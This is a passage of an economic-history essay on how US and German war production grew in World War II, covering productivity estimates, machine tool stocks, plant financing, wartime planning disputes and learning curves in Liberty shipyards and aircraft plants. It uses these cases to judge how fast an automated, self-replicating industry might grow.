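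His explanation begins with the sudden change of products. Rockoff cites Field's example of Ford's switch from the Model T to the Model A in 1927. Ford still had its factories, but it had to retool its entire production line, and output fell from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927. By February 1929 it had sold a million of the new model. In 1942 much of American manufacturing went through a similar change at the same time.

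Shortages further disrupted production. In a short piece for the books blog The Page 99 Test (2022), Field describes companies that hoarded materials and competed to speed up their own deliveries, so that other factories ran intermittently and machines stood idle. Some workers lost their jobs because their employers had too low a priority to obtain materials, which people at the time called "priorities unemployment". Japan also cut off natural rubber, and the war at sea reduced the supply of petroleum to the East Coast.

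Learning curves, which show labour or cost per unit falling as a factory makes more of the same product, seem to suggest the opposite. Field reconciles the two with an imaginary economy that makes only heavy bombers. It builds B-24s at a falling cost, stops, retools, and starts building B-29s at a much higher cost, which then also falls. Unit costs are falling at almost every moment, but whether productivity is higher at the end depends on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth. A B-29 cost about three times as much on average. If it was worth three B-24s, bombing capacity cost the same as before, and if it was worth two, each unit of capacity cost 50 per cent more.

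Market prices cannot settle that question, because the government was the only buyer. Munitions made up about 40 per cent of manufacturing output in 1944, so the estimate for the war years depends heavily on how one values them. Field adjusts for inflation with the prices of consumer goods. Consumer prices in general rose by about 20 per cent from 1941 to 1944. If his price indexes rose as fast but munitions prices stayed flat, real manufacturing output in 1944 was about 8 per cent higher than he calculates, and productivity fell by about 3 per cent rather than 10.

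During the war, Commerce Department economists assumed that munitions prices were flat, and a later official price index for defence goods shows that they fell. Field points out that the economists made this assumption because they lacked data, and that prominent researchers disputed it at the time. He also rejects the Federal Reserve's production index as a check, because by 1944 more than half of it was estimated from hours worked, adjusted upward using optimistic guesses about productivity.

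He puts more weight on a comparison between 1941 and 1948, two years in which factories mostly made civilian goods. The calculation is

productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

Output grew by 1.98 per cent a year, labour by 1.94 and capital by 6.75, which implies that total factor productivity fell by 1.40 per cent a year. In 2018 Field used the same figures for output and labour but counted only privately owned capital, which grew by 3.90 per cent a year, and he estimated a fall of 0.55 per cent. More than half of the decline in the later estimate therefore comes from including the plants and equipment that the government had paid for. Some of this capital was specialized for weapons that nobody ordered after 1945, so the later estimate reflects what the war left behind more than how well the factories ran in 1943.

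The direction of the wartime change in Field's figures is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The figures still make it hard to attribute the surge in output to a large, general rise in efficiency. Losman and colleagues list large gains in labour productivity among the causes, and data on individual products support this, but across manufacturing as a whole the evidence favours explanations based on more inputs and a different mix of products.

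### The 2025 symposium

In 2025 the journal *Social Science History* published a symposium on Field's 2022 book, *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War*. Most contributors accepted the book's main argument. The symposium's introduction, *Economics of the Second World War*, suggests that the American decline in productivity was probably not unusual among war economies. Field reports that Geloso (2025), in *Understating the economic consequences of wartime mobilization*, offers supporting data from Canada. He adds that research on the Korean, Vietnam and Reagan-era build-ups also found that manufacturing productivity fell in the first years after defence spending rose.

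Meyer (2025), in *Commentary on The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, raises the common objection that inexperienced recruits lowered the average skill of the workforce, which would explain part of the decline without any fault in organization. Field does not adjust for skill. He answers that employers valued women for work such as assembling small parts, and that the change of products had made much of the older workers' experience less useful. The second point is stronger, but it shows only that the skill gap narrowed.

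The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced. In a 2016 book, he argued that wartime production taught manufacturers lessons that permanently raised their efficiency. Field replies that even if efficiency had risen during the war, most of the learning concerned particular products that the country soon stopped making.

Rockoff finds the absence of a miracle encouraging, because if the United States converted its economy by hard work and heavy spending, it could do so again to move from fossil fuels to renewable energy. He also thinks the war may have given engineers and managers a confidence that doesn't show up in Field's figures, and Field agrees that this is hard to test.

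*Comments on Alexander Field* (Mitch 2025) considers whether the country could have mobilized more quickly in 1942 and 1943. Field finds it hard to see how. Gropman believes that better organization would have produced more weapons sooner, but the two views conflict less than they appear to, because much of the delay Gropman criticizes came before Pearl Harbor. Mobilization could have started faster in that earlier period, when the arms share rose only from 2 to 10 per cent in two years and the country had idle workers and plants.

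## Building new plants and machine tools

Between the start of 1940 and the end of 1944, the number of machine tools in American metalworking factories rose by 69 per cent, a doubling time of about 6.6 years. Aircraft output doubled about once a year over roughly the same period. Converted car plants and newly hired workers explain much of the difference, but the country also had to build factories and fill them with machines. The stock of machine tools is the closest wartime statistic to what a self-replicating industrial base would have to double.

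### Why machine tools are worth counting

Lathes shape shafts and screws, including those of other lathes, and grinders and milling machines also make parts for machines like themselves. TIME's *Tooling up for 44-54?* (1942) described toolmaking as the industry that "makes the machines that make the machinery". Mason Britton, a former publisher of the trade magazine American Machinist, worked out the government's priorities for machine tools. He found officials convinced that the country needed new plants but generally unaware that the buildings would be worthless without tools, according to *1940s*, the magazine's history of the decade. Gropman reports that in 1941 an official who surveyed the aircraft industry found machine tools to be the most serious shortage in defence production. Machine tools are still closely tied to manufacturing capacity, and *Machine Tools* (Landau-Taylor and Dixon-Luinenburg,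 2021) treats a country's consumption of them as a strong indicator of that capacity.

The count leaves out furnaces, power stations and chemical plants, and it doesn't include how many hours a day each machine ran. It also counts a simple bench lathe the same as a multiple-spindle automatic lathe, although in wartime Germany the bench lathe cost as little as 1,500 Reichsmarks and the automatic nearly 28,000.

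### The American and German stocks

*Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (Ristuccia and Tooze, 2013) gives the fullest comparison. Its United States figures come from surveys that *American Machinist* carried out every five years from 1925 to 1945. In 1935 the magazine sent out 10,000 questionnaires, and the replies seem to have covered between 15 and 50 per cent of the workers in each industry. The magazine then scaled up the machine counts by employment. This assumes that companies that didn't reply had as many machines per worker as those that did, which nobody can now check.

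For Germany, Ristuccia and Tooze found unpublished government censuses from 1935 and 1938 that list 174 types of machine in 27 branches of metalworking. The censuses appear to cover every plant with more than five employees. For the war years, Ristuccia and Tooze rely on sales records and less detailed published figures. Their totals for both countries include presses, welding equipment and some other fixed machinery as well as machine tools proper.

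The article gives the American stock of machine tools as 896,000 at the beginning of 1940 and 1,518,000 at the end of 1944, which implies a doubling time of 6.6 years. It also gives a higher total for 1940, about 941,000, with no explanation for the difference. With that figure, the doubling time is a little over seven years.

Roughly a quarter of the wartime increase in machines only brought American factories back to their 1930 level. They had about 1,048,000 machines that year, then scrapped more than they bought over the next decade because of the Depression.

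Machine tool output grew as fast as that of many weapons. TIME put it at $200 million in 1939 and, in a 1942 article, at $775 million for 1941, so output was doubling about once a year. Ristuccia and Tooze report that shipments rose from $100 million a year from 1929 to 1938 to an average of $100 million a month between April 1942 and June 1943.

A twelvefold rise in shipments produced such modest growth in the stock because the industry had been tiny compared with the stock it served. The average machine that American factories added during the war cost about $5,500. At that price, shipments of $100 million a year amount to 18,000 machines, or 2 per cent of the 1940 stock, too few to replace those that wear out. The wartime peak of $1.2 billion a year amounts to about 218,000 machines, or a quarter of the 1940 stock. Prices were lower in the 1930s, so the figure of 18,000 is somewhat too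 small, but not by enough to remove the contrast.

The total also conceals large differences between types.

| American machines | January 1940 | January 1945 | Growth factor | Doubling time of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types counted | 896,000 | 1,518,000 | 1.7 | 6.6 years |
| Planers | 15,200 | 16,400 | 1.1 | 47 years |
| Lathes | 235,000 | 419,000 | 1.8 | 6.0 years |
| Production grinders | 57,000 | 159,000 | 2.8 | 3.4 years |
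| Electric arc welders | 35,000 | 147,000 | 4.2 | 2.4 years |
| Centreless grinders | 3,100 | 14,800 | 4.8 | 2.2 years |
| Precision boring machines | 2,500 | 15,600 | 6.3 | 1.9 years |
| Thread grinders | 770 | 5,900 | 7.7 | 1.7 years |

Centreless grinders were in great demand, partly because the operator didn't have to fix each part between two centres before starting work, as on a lathe. The operator drops the part between two wheels turning against each other, and it falls out at the bottom when it has reached the right diameter. Detroit's car companies had relied on these machines to make engine parts, and the aircraft programme needed hundreds of thousands of engines.

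Ristuccia and Tooze list ten such "bottleneck" types, whose numbers each grew by a factor of 3.5 to 8 in five years. Together they rose from about 67,000 machines to 318,000, doubling every 27 months, and accounted for two-fifths of the growth in the total stock. Nearly two-thirds of the 318,000 were welding machines. The other types combined grew at a rate that would take more than nine years to double them. American industry could evidently expand particular kinds of capital quickly when it gave them priority, though here too the fastest growth started from very small numbers.

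Weighting machines by price captures part of this shift towards better tools. Measured at 1942 American prices, the value of the American stock grew by 86 per cent from 1939 to 1944, a doubling time of 5.6 years.

Germany had about 990,000 machines in 1938 and 1,565,000 at the beginning of 1945, a growth rate that would double the stock in about ten years. It ended the war with slightly more machine tools than the United States, and 47 per cent more for each metalworker. Yet in 1944 its factories produced less than a fifth of the weight of airframes that American factories did. American officials who studied German industry after the war suspected that its companies had hoarded old general-purpose tools as protection against inflation. Ristuccia and Tooze accept that there may have been some hoarding, but show that the increase came from new purchases, many of them modern. German factories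 did keep buying simple lathes, however. By the end of the war they had nearly three times as many engine lathes per worker as American factories, but less than a third as many multiple-spindle automatic lathes.

### Capital's small part in the growth of output

A 69 per cent increase in machines cannot by itself explain the growth in output. Ristuccia and Tooze's index of American metalworking output (1929 = 100) rose 4.6-fold, from 83 in 1939 to 382 in 1944. They divide growth among its sources using the same equation as Field, with weights of 0.3 for capital and 0.7 for labour, but they count only machine tools as capital. They attribute 3 to 6 per cent of the growth from 1929 to 1944 to machine tools, 33 per cent to labour, and the rest, at least three-fifths, to total factor productivity.

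Their published breakdown for 1939 to 1944 repeats the output growth of the longer period, apparently by mistake. Their index gives growth of 360 per cent. Machines of the types they could compare increased by 61 per cent, and employment increased by 161 per cent. With these figures, capital contributed 5 per cent of the growth, labour 31 per cent and productivity 64 per cent.

Adding percentages in this way is accurate for small changes but inaccurate for a 4.6-fold rise. With logarithms, capital accounts for 9 per cent of the rise, labour for 44 per cent and productivity for 47 per cent. Capital's share is below a tenth by either method. By the logarithmic calculation, productivity doubled in five years, whereas Field estimates that it fell across all manufacturing from 1941 to 1944.

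The estimates conflict partly because they cover different sectors. Metalworking companies made the weapons and got materials first, while many other manufacturers faced shortages. Ristuccia and Tooze also object that Field's earlier work compared 1929 with 1941 and 1941 with 1948, which leaves out the peak of the war. His later estimate, for 1941 to 1944, includes the peak and is still negative.

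The starting year probably matters more. In 1939 American metalworking was producing 17 per cent less than it had ten years before, so many of its machines must have been idle or running short hours. Running them longer raised output without adding machines, and that gain appears in the equation as productivity. By 1941 the index had passed 180, so about half of the growth from 1939 to 1944, counted in doublings, came before Field's calculation begins. The extra hours continued after that. American Machinist describes toolmakers running at full capacity, with one company, Monarch, adding a second shift. Both estimates also depend on valuing weapons at constant prices, which is as uncertain for metalworking as for manufacturing in general.

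The new machines could have been essential to the country even though their contribution was below a tenth. The equation assumes that a factory can make up for missing machines, at least in part, with more workers. But a company with a thousand lathes and no gear-cutting machine cannot make gears, however many people it hires. Ristuccia and Tooze therefore call the scarce types essential preconditions for growth in output. A relatively small number of new machines allowed the rest of the stock to produce far more. An automated industry with idle or badly matched equipment might get a similar early surge, which would end once every machine was in full use.

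### Who paid for the new plants

Private companies were slow to build weapons plants before Pearl Harbor. Gropman notes that they didn't want to spend their own money preparing for a war that might not come, and they feared being left with factories nobody needed. In 1940 the government let them write off the cost of a defence plant against tax over five years. The Senate Finance Committee approved the proposal by 11 votes to 10.

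In the end the government paid for most of the new plant itself. Jaworski and Fishback (2014), in *World War II*, a survey of the war's effects on the American economy, put new capital investment at more than $26 billion and the federal share at nearly three-quarters. (They also give a federal total of $17 billion, which would be about two-thirds.)

The United States built new plants mainly through the Defense Plant Corporation, a government-owned industrial bank set up in August 1940. It paid for factories and their equipment and leased them to companies, which ran them and had an option to buy them after the war. The companies therefore took little risk. Jaworski and Fishback put the corporation's spending on facilities and equipment at $7 billion. PBS's *Brother, Can You Spare A Billion?*, a history of the official who ran the programme, gives a total of more than $9 billion on 2,300 projects.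 By June 1945 the corporation owned between 10 and 13 per cent of American industrial capacity.

Its share was much larger in the industries that grew fastest. Its investments accounted for 58 per cent of American aluminium smelting and refining, 71 per cent of aircraft and aircraft engine production, 90 per cent of magnesium production and 96 per cent of synthetic rubber production, according to the policy journal American Affairs.

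Magnesium production gives an idea of how long construction took. In the week after Pearl Harbor, officials planned enough new plants to make about 49 million pounds a month. Output peaked at 42 million pounds in January 1944, 25 months later, according to the War Production Board. Annual output in 1944 was nearly 50 times that of 1939, so it doubled about every 11 months on average.

Synthetic rubber was an even newer industry, and the country had very little plant for making it when Japan cut off natural rubber. If all the corporation's rubber plants were new, plants built before the war or with private money accounted for only 4 per cent of production, and capacity must have grown about 25-fold.

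The growth of the rubber programme also left fewer components for other users. Its plants needed some of the same ones as the Navy's escort ships and the refineries that made high-octane aviation fuel, and there weren't enough for all three. According to TIME's *business struggle for power*, the head of the rubber programme, William Jeffers, had to accept 43.6 per cent of what he wanted.

These are the fastest cases of growth in plant during the war, but they are weak evidence about replication because rubber plants don't make the equipment needed to build more rubber plants. Other industries supplied the steel, pumps and machinery, which they could do because the new industry was small compared with them. In the model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, nearly all of the growth came from constant investment from outside the sector (I) and almost none from the sector's own growth rate (g).

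### What the planners wanted

The 6.6 years is not a good measure of how fast people could multiply machines in the 1940s, because they were trying to make as many weapons as possible in 1942, 1943 and 1944. New plants were useful only if they would produce weapons soon enough, and until they did, they took steel, copper and workers away from weapons. Ristuccia and Tooze make the same point about Germany, which could have had another artillery piece for every machine tool it installed.

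American officials argued over this trade-off in 1942. In February the War Production Board set up a Planning Committee under the economist Robert Nathan, with Simon Kuznets, who had helped develop national income accounting, as its chief analyst. Its discussions appear in the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946). At the first meeting Nathan presented an estimate that the United States could produce $40 billion worth of munitions and war construction that year, out of a national income of $105 to $110 billion, but the schedules already totaled $47 billion.

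*The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (Edelstein, 2001) describes the "feasibility dispute", in which the demands of the President and the War and Navy Departments conflicted with Kuznets and Nathan's analysis of output and labour. The dispute led to a key decision about the size of the forces.

Much of the trouble was in construction. By the end of February 1942 the government and private companies had plans for $18.6 billion worth of factories, of which $5.1 billion worth had been built. On 6 April Kuznets told the committee that completion schedules implied about $8 billion of federally financed plant in 1942. Equipping it would take about $1.3 billion worth of machine tools, but toolmakers expected to produce $1.5 billion worth in the whole year, and that output also had to cover exports, replacements, older plants and privately financed ones. Total construction, including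 barracks and housing, would exceed $22 billion, compared with a previous record of $16 billion in a year.

Kuznets had no doubt that the nation could build large numbers of plants if it was willing to give up other uses of the same materials and labour. He wanted officials to ask mainly whether the munitions programme needed the plants. Nathan thought the construction planned for 1942 was clearly beyond the country's means. The two positions are compatible, because Nathan was judging a programme that also included barracks, housing and a record quantity of weapons. Together they imply that the United States could have built capital faster by making fewer weapons.

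The committee leaned towards limiting new construction. One member, Fred Searls, urged strict controls on money for new plants and a review of contracts the government had already signed. He reported that the Army's Ordnance Department had substantially cut its building programme and that some existing plants could double their planned output. Stacy May, the Board's director of statistics, expected much of the effort going into construction to move to munitions in 1943. But Thomas Blaisdell, another member, preferred to risk having too much capacity rather than too little, partly because the enemy might damage some plants. By December the committee was discussing a revised programme for munitions and construction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

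The later record fits May's expectation. Machine tool production peaked in 1942, according to American Machinist, while monthly aircraft output kept rising until March 1944. The magazine does not explain the fall, but the most likely reason is that most of the war plants already had their tools. In 1944 the War Production Board adopted a policy of using idle plants and machinery before approving new construction. It closed about half of the country's aluminium ingot capacity and left several newly finished steel facilities unused. After the war, 300,000 of the roughly 800,000 machine tools the industry had built came onto the market as surplus.

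Gropman says that the United States invested in factories first, whereas Germany got more weapons out of its existing plants. This is a fair description of American policy in 1940 and 1941, although the machine tool counts make the contrast with Germany doubtful. It also fits the weapons-first reading, because the Americans built up their capital for about three years and then let tool production fall, when an industry trying to replicate would have used its new tools to make more tools.

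If toolmakers had kept up their peak rate of 218,000 machines a year from July 1943 to the end of 1944 instead of changing direction, they would have made 327,000 machines in those 18 months. Adding all of these to the actual stock gives about 1,845,000. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that toolmakers actually made no machines in that period, when they certainly made some. The doubling time would have fallen from 6.6 years to 4.8 at best. A shorter doubling time would have required the toolmaking industry itself to keep growing.

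### Whether labour and materials would have stopped faster growth

The planners' priorities may have made little difference, because the country would have run out of materials or workers anyway. Materials were certainly short. Kuznets estimated that the factories and military building planned for 1942 would take 13 to 14 million tons of steel. Ralph Watkins, who sat in for Blaisdell at some meetings, added about 4 million tons for non-military construction, which brought the total to about a fifth of the country's production. The copper shortage was worse, and after the committee set aside the copper it considered untouchable, the Army, the Navy and war construction together faced a cut of about 40 per cent. Gropman cites the historian Alan Milward's finding that the government helped build completely new factories that had no prospect of getting raw materials.

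But these shortages arose in a programme that was building both plants and weapons. On 7 April Searls told the committee that Army contracts would yield 670,000 tons of ammunition a month by early 1943, at least six times as much as the country could ship. Making less ammunition would have released copper for other uses. An economy that put capital goods first could have had much more metal for machines, but it would have made fewer weapons in 1942 and 1943.

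The evidence on labour is more mixed. *Mobilizing Labor*, a chapter in the Bureau of the Budget's history of the wartime administration, concludes that shortages of workers were never as critical as those of raw materials and machine tools. Shortages of unskilled and industrial workers became acute only in 1943, and then only in a few areas. But skilled metalworkers were scarce in many places from the autumn of 1940, and toolmaking was one of the few industries already working more than 40 hours a week before Pearl Harbor. Employers coped by splitting skilled jobs into simpler ones and promoting half-trained workers, which is harder to do when making precision grinders than when making shell cases. The shortage of skilled workers probably slowed the early growth in machine tools, regardless of what planners wanted.

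The United States had enough workers to run more machines. From 1939 to 1944, employment in American metalworking grew 2.6-fold while the number of machines grew only 1.6-fold, so each machine had many more workers by the end. At the German ratio of machines to workers, the American workforce of early 1945 would have had about 2.2 million machine tools instead of 1.5 million. Reaching that number from the 1940 stock in five years would have required a doubling time of 3.8 years. The extra 700,000 machines would have cost about $4 billion at wartime prices, less than a tenth of the value of the country's combat munitions output in 1944, though they would also have needed buildings and power.

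The German ratio is a generous standard, since many of those machines were simple lathes that may have sat idle for much of the day. Still, a reasonable guess is that the United States could have doubled its machine tools in about four years if it had prioritized capital goods from 1940 and accepted a much weaker army in the meantime. Further doublings would have been harder. By late 1944, foundries, steel mills and most aircraft plants were short of workers, and a second doubling would have needed either several million more operators or machines that could run without them.

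## Learning and simpler designs in shipyards and aircraft plants

American shipyards delivered a greater weight of ships in 1944 than in 1943 with about 5 per cent fewer workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* (1945) credits this largely to experience, since many yards had by then been building the same type of ship for a long time. Each unit takes less work when managers find a better order for the tasks, workers spoil fewer parts, and designers leave out whatever the product can do without. These savings raise output without adding workers or productive capital, but further savings get harder to find.

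### The learning curve

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aircraft falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. German officials knew of the effect even earlier, from a 1929 doctoral thesis by Wolfram von Richthofen, who later ran aircraft development at the aviation ministry. If L(1) is the labour needed for the first unit and p is the fraction saved with each doubling, the labour needed for the nth unit is

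L(n) = L(1) × n^(−b), where b = −ln(1 − p) / ln 2

Suppose the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours and each doubling of cumulative output cuts the hours per aircraft by 20 per cent, so that b is 0.32. The second aircraft takes 80,000 hours, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. If the plant's workers put in a million hours every month, output grows as follows.

| Aircraft built so far | Hours per aircraft | Aircraft per month | Months since the start |
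|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 10 | 0 |
| 9 | about 50,000 | 20 | 0.6 |
| 74 | about 25,000 | 40 | 2.6 |
| 639 | about 12,500 | 80 | 12 |
| 5,500 | about 6,250 | 160 | 51 |

Output doubles for the first time in under three weeks, but the fourth doubling takes more than three years. If the workers put in H hours a month and have built N aircraft after t months, then Ht is roughly L(1) × N^(1−b) / (1 − b). Solving for N shows that monthly output grows in proportion to t^(b/(1−b)), here t^0.47. Output therefore doubles each time the plant's age grows by a factor of about 4.3. A self-building factory like the one in the first section would instead keep the same doubling time.

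### The Liberty ship programme

The best-known wartime case is the Liberty ship, a plain, slow cargo vessel 441 feet long that could carry 10,800 tons. The US Maritime Commission, which oversaw merchant shipbuilding, began the programme in 1941. By the usual count, eighteen yards built 2,710 of them. Liberty ships made up about three-fifths of the merchant tonnage that American yards delivered from 1942 to 1944.

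The Commission chose a single standard design and cut all but essential equipment, so yards could make the same parts repeatedly. The yards also moved much of the work away from the ways, the berths where workers assemble a hull before launching it. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) describes a typical yard as a kind of conveyor belt. Steel plates came in on the landward side, workers welded them into large sections in a prefabrication area, and cranes lifted the sections onto the hull. The yard usually laid another keel on the empty way within a day of a launch. A yard's output depended mainly on how many ways it had and how long each ship stayed on one, so halving that time could double the number of launches without adding a way.

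Welding made up about a third of the direct labour. In the prefabrication area, workers could turn the plates to a convenient angle or use automatic welding machines. Welding also saved the yards from drilling thousands of holes and lining them up for rivets. The yards with the lowest labour requirements had cranes that could lift 80 tons, compared with the more usual 20, and these yards could build an entire deckhouse on land before laying the keel.

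Thompson reports that output per hour of labour across the programme rose by an average of 40 per cent a year over three years. This average understates how fast individual yards improved, because they joined the programme at different times. At the nine yards that delivered at least 100 Liberty ships by October 1944, each yard's first ten ships took an average of 205 days from keel laying to delivery, and ships 41 to 50 took 59. At the four largest yards, ships 191 to 200 took 32 days.

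The Bureau of Labor Statistics also gives the hours per ship at each yard. The following averages cover the same four yards throughout.

| Ships in order of delivery | Hours per ship |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1,043,000 |
| 11–20 | 896,000 |
| 41–50 | 686,000 |
| 91–100 | 528,000 |
| 191–200 | 396,000 |
| 291–300 | 384,000 |

The bureau compares the final figure with 1,310,000 hours for the first ten ships at all yards, which exaggerates the gain because smaller yards started out less efficient. At the four largest yards, hours per ship fell by 63 per cent, or about 16 per cent per doubling. This is within the range of 12 to 24 per cent that Allan Searle, an early analyst of the programme, found for individual yards. The decline was uneven, averaging 15 per cent per doubling over the first hundred ships and about 25 per cent between the hundredth and the two-hundredth. Over the next hundred ships,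 hours fell by only 3 per cent, whereas a steady decline of 16 per cent per doubling would have reduced them by 10 per cent.

### Thompson's evidence on cranes and cracked hulls

Economists long treated these figures as unusually clean evidence of learning. In a 1965 study, Leonard Rapping found that each doubling of a yard's cumulative output was associated with 11 to 34 per cent more output from the same inputs. But Rapping had no data on cranes or machinery, so he measured capital by the number of shipways, which hardly changed at any one yard.

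Thompson found records in the National Archives of yard investment and of each ship's labour requirements and later hull fractures. He concentrated on Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles. Its first ship took 1.73 million labour hours and 273 days, and its best took 406,000 labour hours and 31 days. The Maritime Commission initially approved $9.1 million for fourteen shipways and their supporting facilities, a third of what it eventually approved. In January 1942, after Calship had laid nineteen keels, the Commission approved $2.8 million more, mainly for prefabrication buildings and welding equipment. In June it added $1.9 million for cranes that could lift larger sections and for more welding equipment.

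The new equipment may itself have been a result of learning, if experience showed managers what to buy. Thompson answers that the approvals followed sudden increases in orders. The January and June approvals, for instance, came on the same days as contracts for 109 and 60 more ships. But he also quotes Howard Vickery, the Commission's vice-chairman, who told Congress that requests for money often came from people thinking of something new they wanted. Probably some of the investment was a response to new orders and some came from experience.

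The yards also saved time by doing worse work. In early 1942 the agency that coordinated safety inspections told them that early completion mattered more than full durability. Some welders, paid extra for speed, filled joints with loose metal and welded over it. In January 1943 a day-old tanker, the Schenectady, split in two at an Oregon dock in calm water. By June 1946, 394 Liberty ships, about 15 per cent of the fleet, had suffered fractures that endangered the ship or could grow until they did.

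At Calship, ships built with less labour were more likely to crack. Thompson estimates that, for ships begun before May 1943, cutting direct labour from 1.25 million hours to 350,000 raised the chance of a fracture from almost zero to nearly a third. Design changes then lowered the chance to about a tenth. But he calculates that the expected cost of fractures never exceeded 3 per cent of the labour the first ships needed, so lower quality explains little of the labour saving.

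Thompson attributes much more to capital. In his 1997 calculation, the yard's completion accounts for a 45 per cent fall in hours per ship during the first year, and later growth in capital accounts for a 70 per cent fall. Growth in employment pushed hours up by 30 per cent. On average, about 5 per cent of the reduction remains unexplained, which he takes to mean that learning contributed almost nothing.

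That conclusion goes further than his method allows. He attributes the whole improvement over the first twenty ships to the completion of the yard, although learning should have been fastest then. For the later ships, his equation includes capital and employment but not experience. To correct for errors in the capital data, he also uses cumulative output and the date to predict how much capital the yard had. If experience did reduce labour, his estimate of capital's effect would therefore include much of the effect of experience. He finds that doubling the yard's capital would cut labour per ship by two-thirds, which is a large effect for cranes and welding machines and suggests that this happened.

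The published version, Thompson (2001), makes the weaker claim that estimates of learning are sensitive to the new capital data and that yards gained part of their productivity by sacrificing quality. Learning at the Liberty yards was probably real but considerably smaller than Rapping's figures imply. A more precise estimate is difficult because the yards kept adding equipment as they gained experience.

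Evidence from other products also suggests that experience explains only part of the fall in costs. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, assembled 152 monthly series on labour productivity and data on falling costs for more than 500 military products. In peacetime, cumulative output and time usually rise together, so their effects are hard to separate, but wartime orders climbed, levelled off and fell, which made the effects easier to tell apart. They attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience with the particular product and half to a general trend over time. Their measure of experience also includes the effects of anything that grew with it, such as research, so it is broader than what workers learned on the job.

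### Aircraft plants under pressure

Studies of learning also have trouble separating cause from effect. If the military gave the largest orders to the plants it expected to perform best, those plants would end up with both the most experience and the highest productivity, even if experience taught them nothing. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024) avoids this problem in its study of American aircraft plants.

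The data in Ilzetzki's 2023 working paper come mainly from monthly reports that manufacturers sent to the Army Air Forces. They cover 61 plants and 83 models, in 204 combinations of plant and model. Each plant reported the hours of direct labour, including subcontractors' work, that went into the last aircraft it delivered that month, and how much floor space it used. The plants that had built the most by May 1945 were already more productive sixteen months earlier, as one would expect if the military favoured productive plants.

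Ilzetzki therefore looks for changes in demand unrelated to how well a plant performed. For a plant making one model of bomber, he uses the output of all other bomber plants. That total rose and fell mainly with strategy. Demand for bombers surged after Pearl Harbor, and demand for fighters surged again in 1943, when it became clear that bombers needed escorts. He then compares how productivity changed on lines whose type of aircraft was suddenly in greater demand with how it changed on other lines.

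Each additional 1 per cent of demand raised output per unit of labour and capital combined by about a third of 1 per cent within a year. A plant with 10 per cent more orders could therefore meet about a third of the increase through greater efficiency, but needed more workers, floor space or working hours for the rest.

Productivity gains were largest where capacity was tight. Ilzetzki measures tightness by how heavily a plant used its shifts early in the war. For the same rise in demand, the more heavily used half of the plants gained 60 per cent more in output per hour than the others, and twice as much in output per combined unit of labour and capital. The busier plants tended to be older, but allowing for age did not weaken the result.

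A plausible explanation is that a plant with spare capacity can meet new orders by adding a shift, while one already running long hours has more reason to reorganize. Before the war, companies built aircraft largely by hand because orders were too small and irregular to justify assembly lines. Under pressure, they adopted standardized parts and line production, sent more work to feeder plants and tried to reduce absenteeism. From January 1942, the number of aircraft produced rose about 3.5-fold, while labour hours and floor space each rose about 2.5-fold. Output per labour hour and per unit of floor space therefore rose about 40 per cent by number of aircraft and about 250 per cent by weight.

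It is less clear how much of this depended on experience. Once Ilzetzki accounts for a plant's current output, the effect of its cumulative output fades quickly, so large orders may have mattered more than long practice. But in one of Lafond's cases, the hours needed to build each Ford M-20 armoured car kept falling even after monthly output had dropped well below its peak of 400. The distinction matters because gains from experience can outlast a surge in orders, while gains from scale may not.

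### Germany's "armament miracle"

An official index of German arms output more than tripled between early 1942 and July 1944. Many historians credited Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in February 1942, and his reforms. Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, tested this account with the annual audits of seven companies that represented about half of German aircraft producers. Most of the seven took part in a programme, planned in 1938, to build the twin-engined Ju 88 bomber in very large numbers.

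At three of the companies, the average Ju 88 took 100,000 labour hours to build in October 1939 and 15,317 in August 1941, before Speer took office. By 1943 Junkers, which had designed the bomber, needed only about 7,000. Across the seven companies, value added per production worker (sales less the cost of bought-in materials and parts) grew by 17.3 per cent a year in 1938 and 1939, but only 3.5 per cent in 1942 and 3.7 per cent in 1943.

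Hours per Ju 88 fell about fourteenfold, while the yearly growth rates from 1938 to 1943 compound to a gain of only about 70 per cent. Falling aircraft prices hold down the growth rates, and the Ju 88 figure starts from an especially laborious stage of production. Both measures show the fastest improvement before 1942. After that, the companies raised output mainly by adding plant and workers and using their capacity more fully. Many of the workers were foreign civilians, prisoners of war or concentration camp prisoners whom the companies exploited as forced labour.

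The index made the change under Speer look more sudden than it was, because his staff chose two months of low output as its starting point. One of the most important reforms, the fixed-price contract, was also older than it seemed in the aircraft industry. The aviation ministry had moved to these contracts in 1937, which let companies keep at least part of what they saved by cutting costs. Budrass, Scherner and Streb (2010), in *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing*, argue that growth was continuous and note that investment in capacity began before the war. Their evidence is strong for aircraft, which made up about 40 per cent of German arms production, but it does not settle what happened in tanks or ammunition.

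The audits also suggest that managers did most of the learning. Junkers lost between a fifth and a third of its employees each year, and new recruits made up about 40 per cent of the workforce, which meant that many people left before becoming skilled. The improvements came from assembly lines, interchangeable parts and the division of tasks, which remained when workers left. At the aircraft maker Siebel, the number of workers needed for the final assembly of a Ju 88 fell from 9 to 2.2 between 1941 and 1943. A factory with no human workers could in principle improve in the same way.

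### What happened when the product changed

Much of the learning at a plant applied only to the product it was making. The Heinkel plant at Oranienburg switched from complete bombers to Ju 88 wings in 1940, to a new bomber in 1942 and to fighters about two years later. It had the highest output per worker of the seven companies in 1940, but five of the others had overtaken it by 1942. An influx of untrained prisoners added to the disruption from 1942, but the decline had begun with the first switch. Smaller changes did less harm. A new version of the Ju 88 raised labour requirements in the spring of 1941, but they had returned to their earlier trend by June.

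American yards had a similar setback when they moved from Liberty ships to Victory ships, which were faster and more complicated. The first thirty Liberty ships at each yard had averaged about a million labor hours each, and the largest yards had since cut this to under 400,000. The first 74 Victory ships of one cargo type averaged 850,000. Most of the saving was lost, although the more demanding design accounted for part of the extra work.

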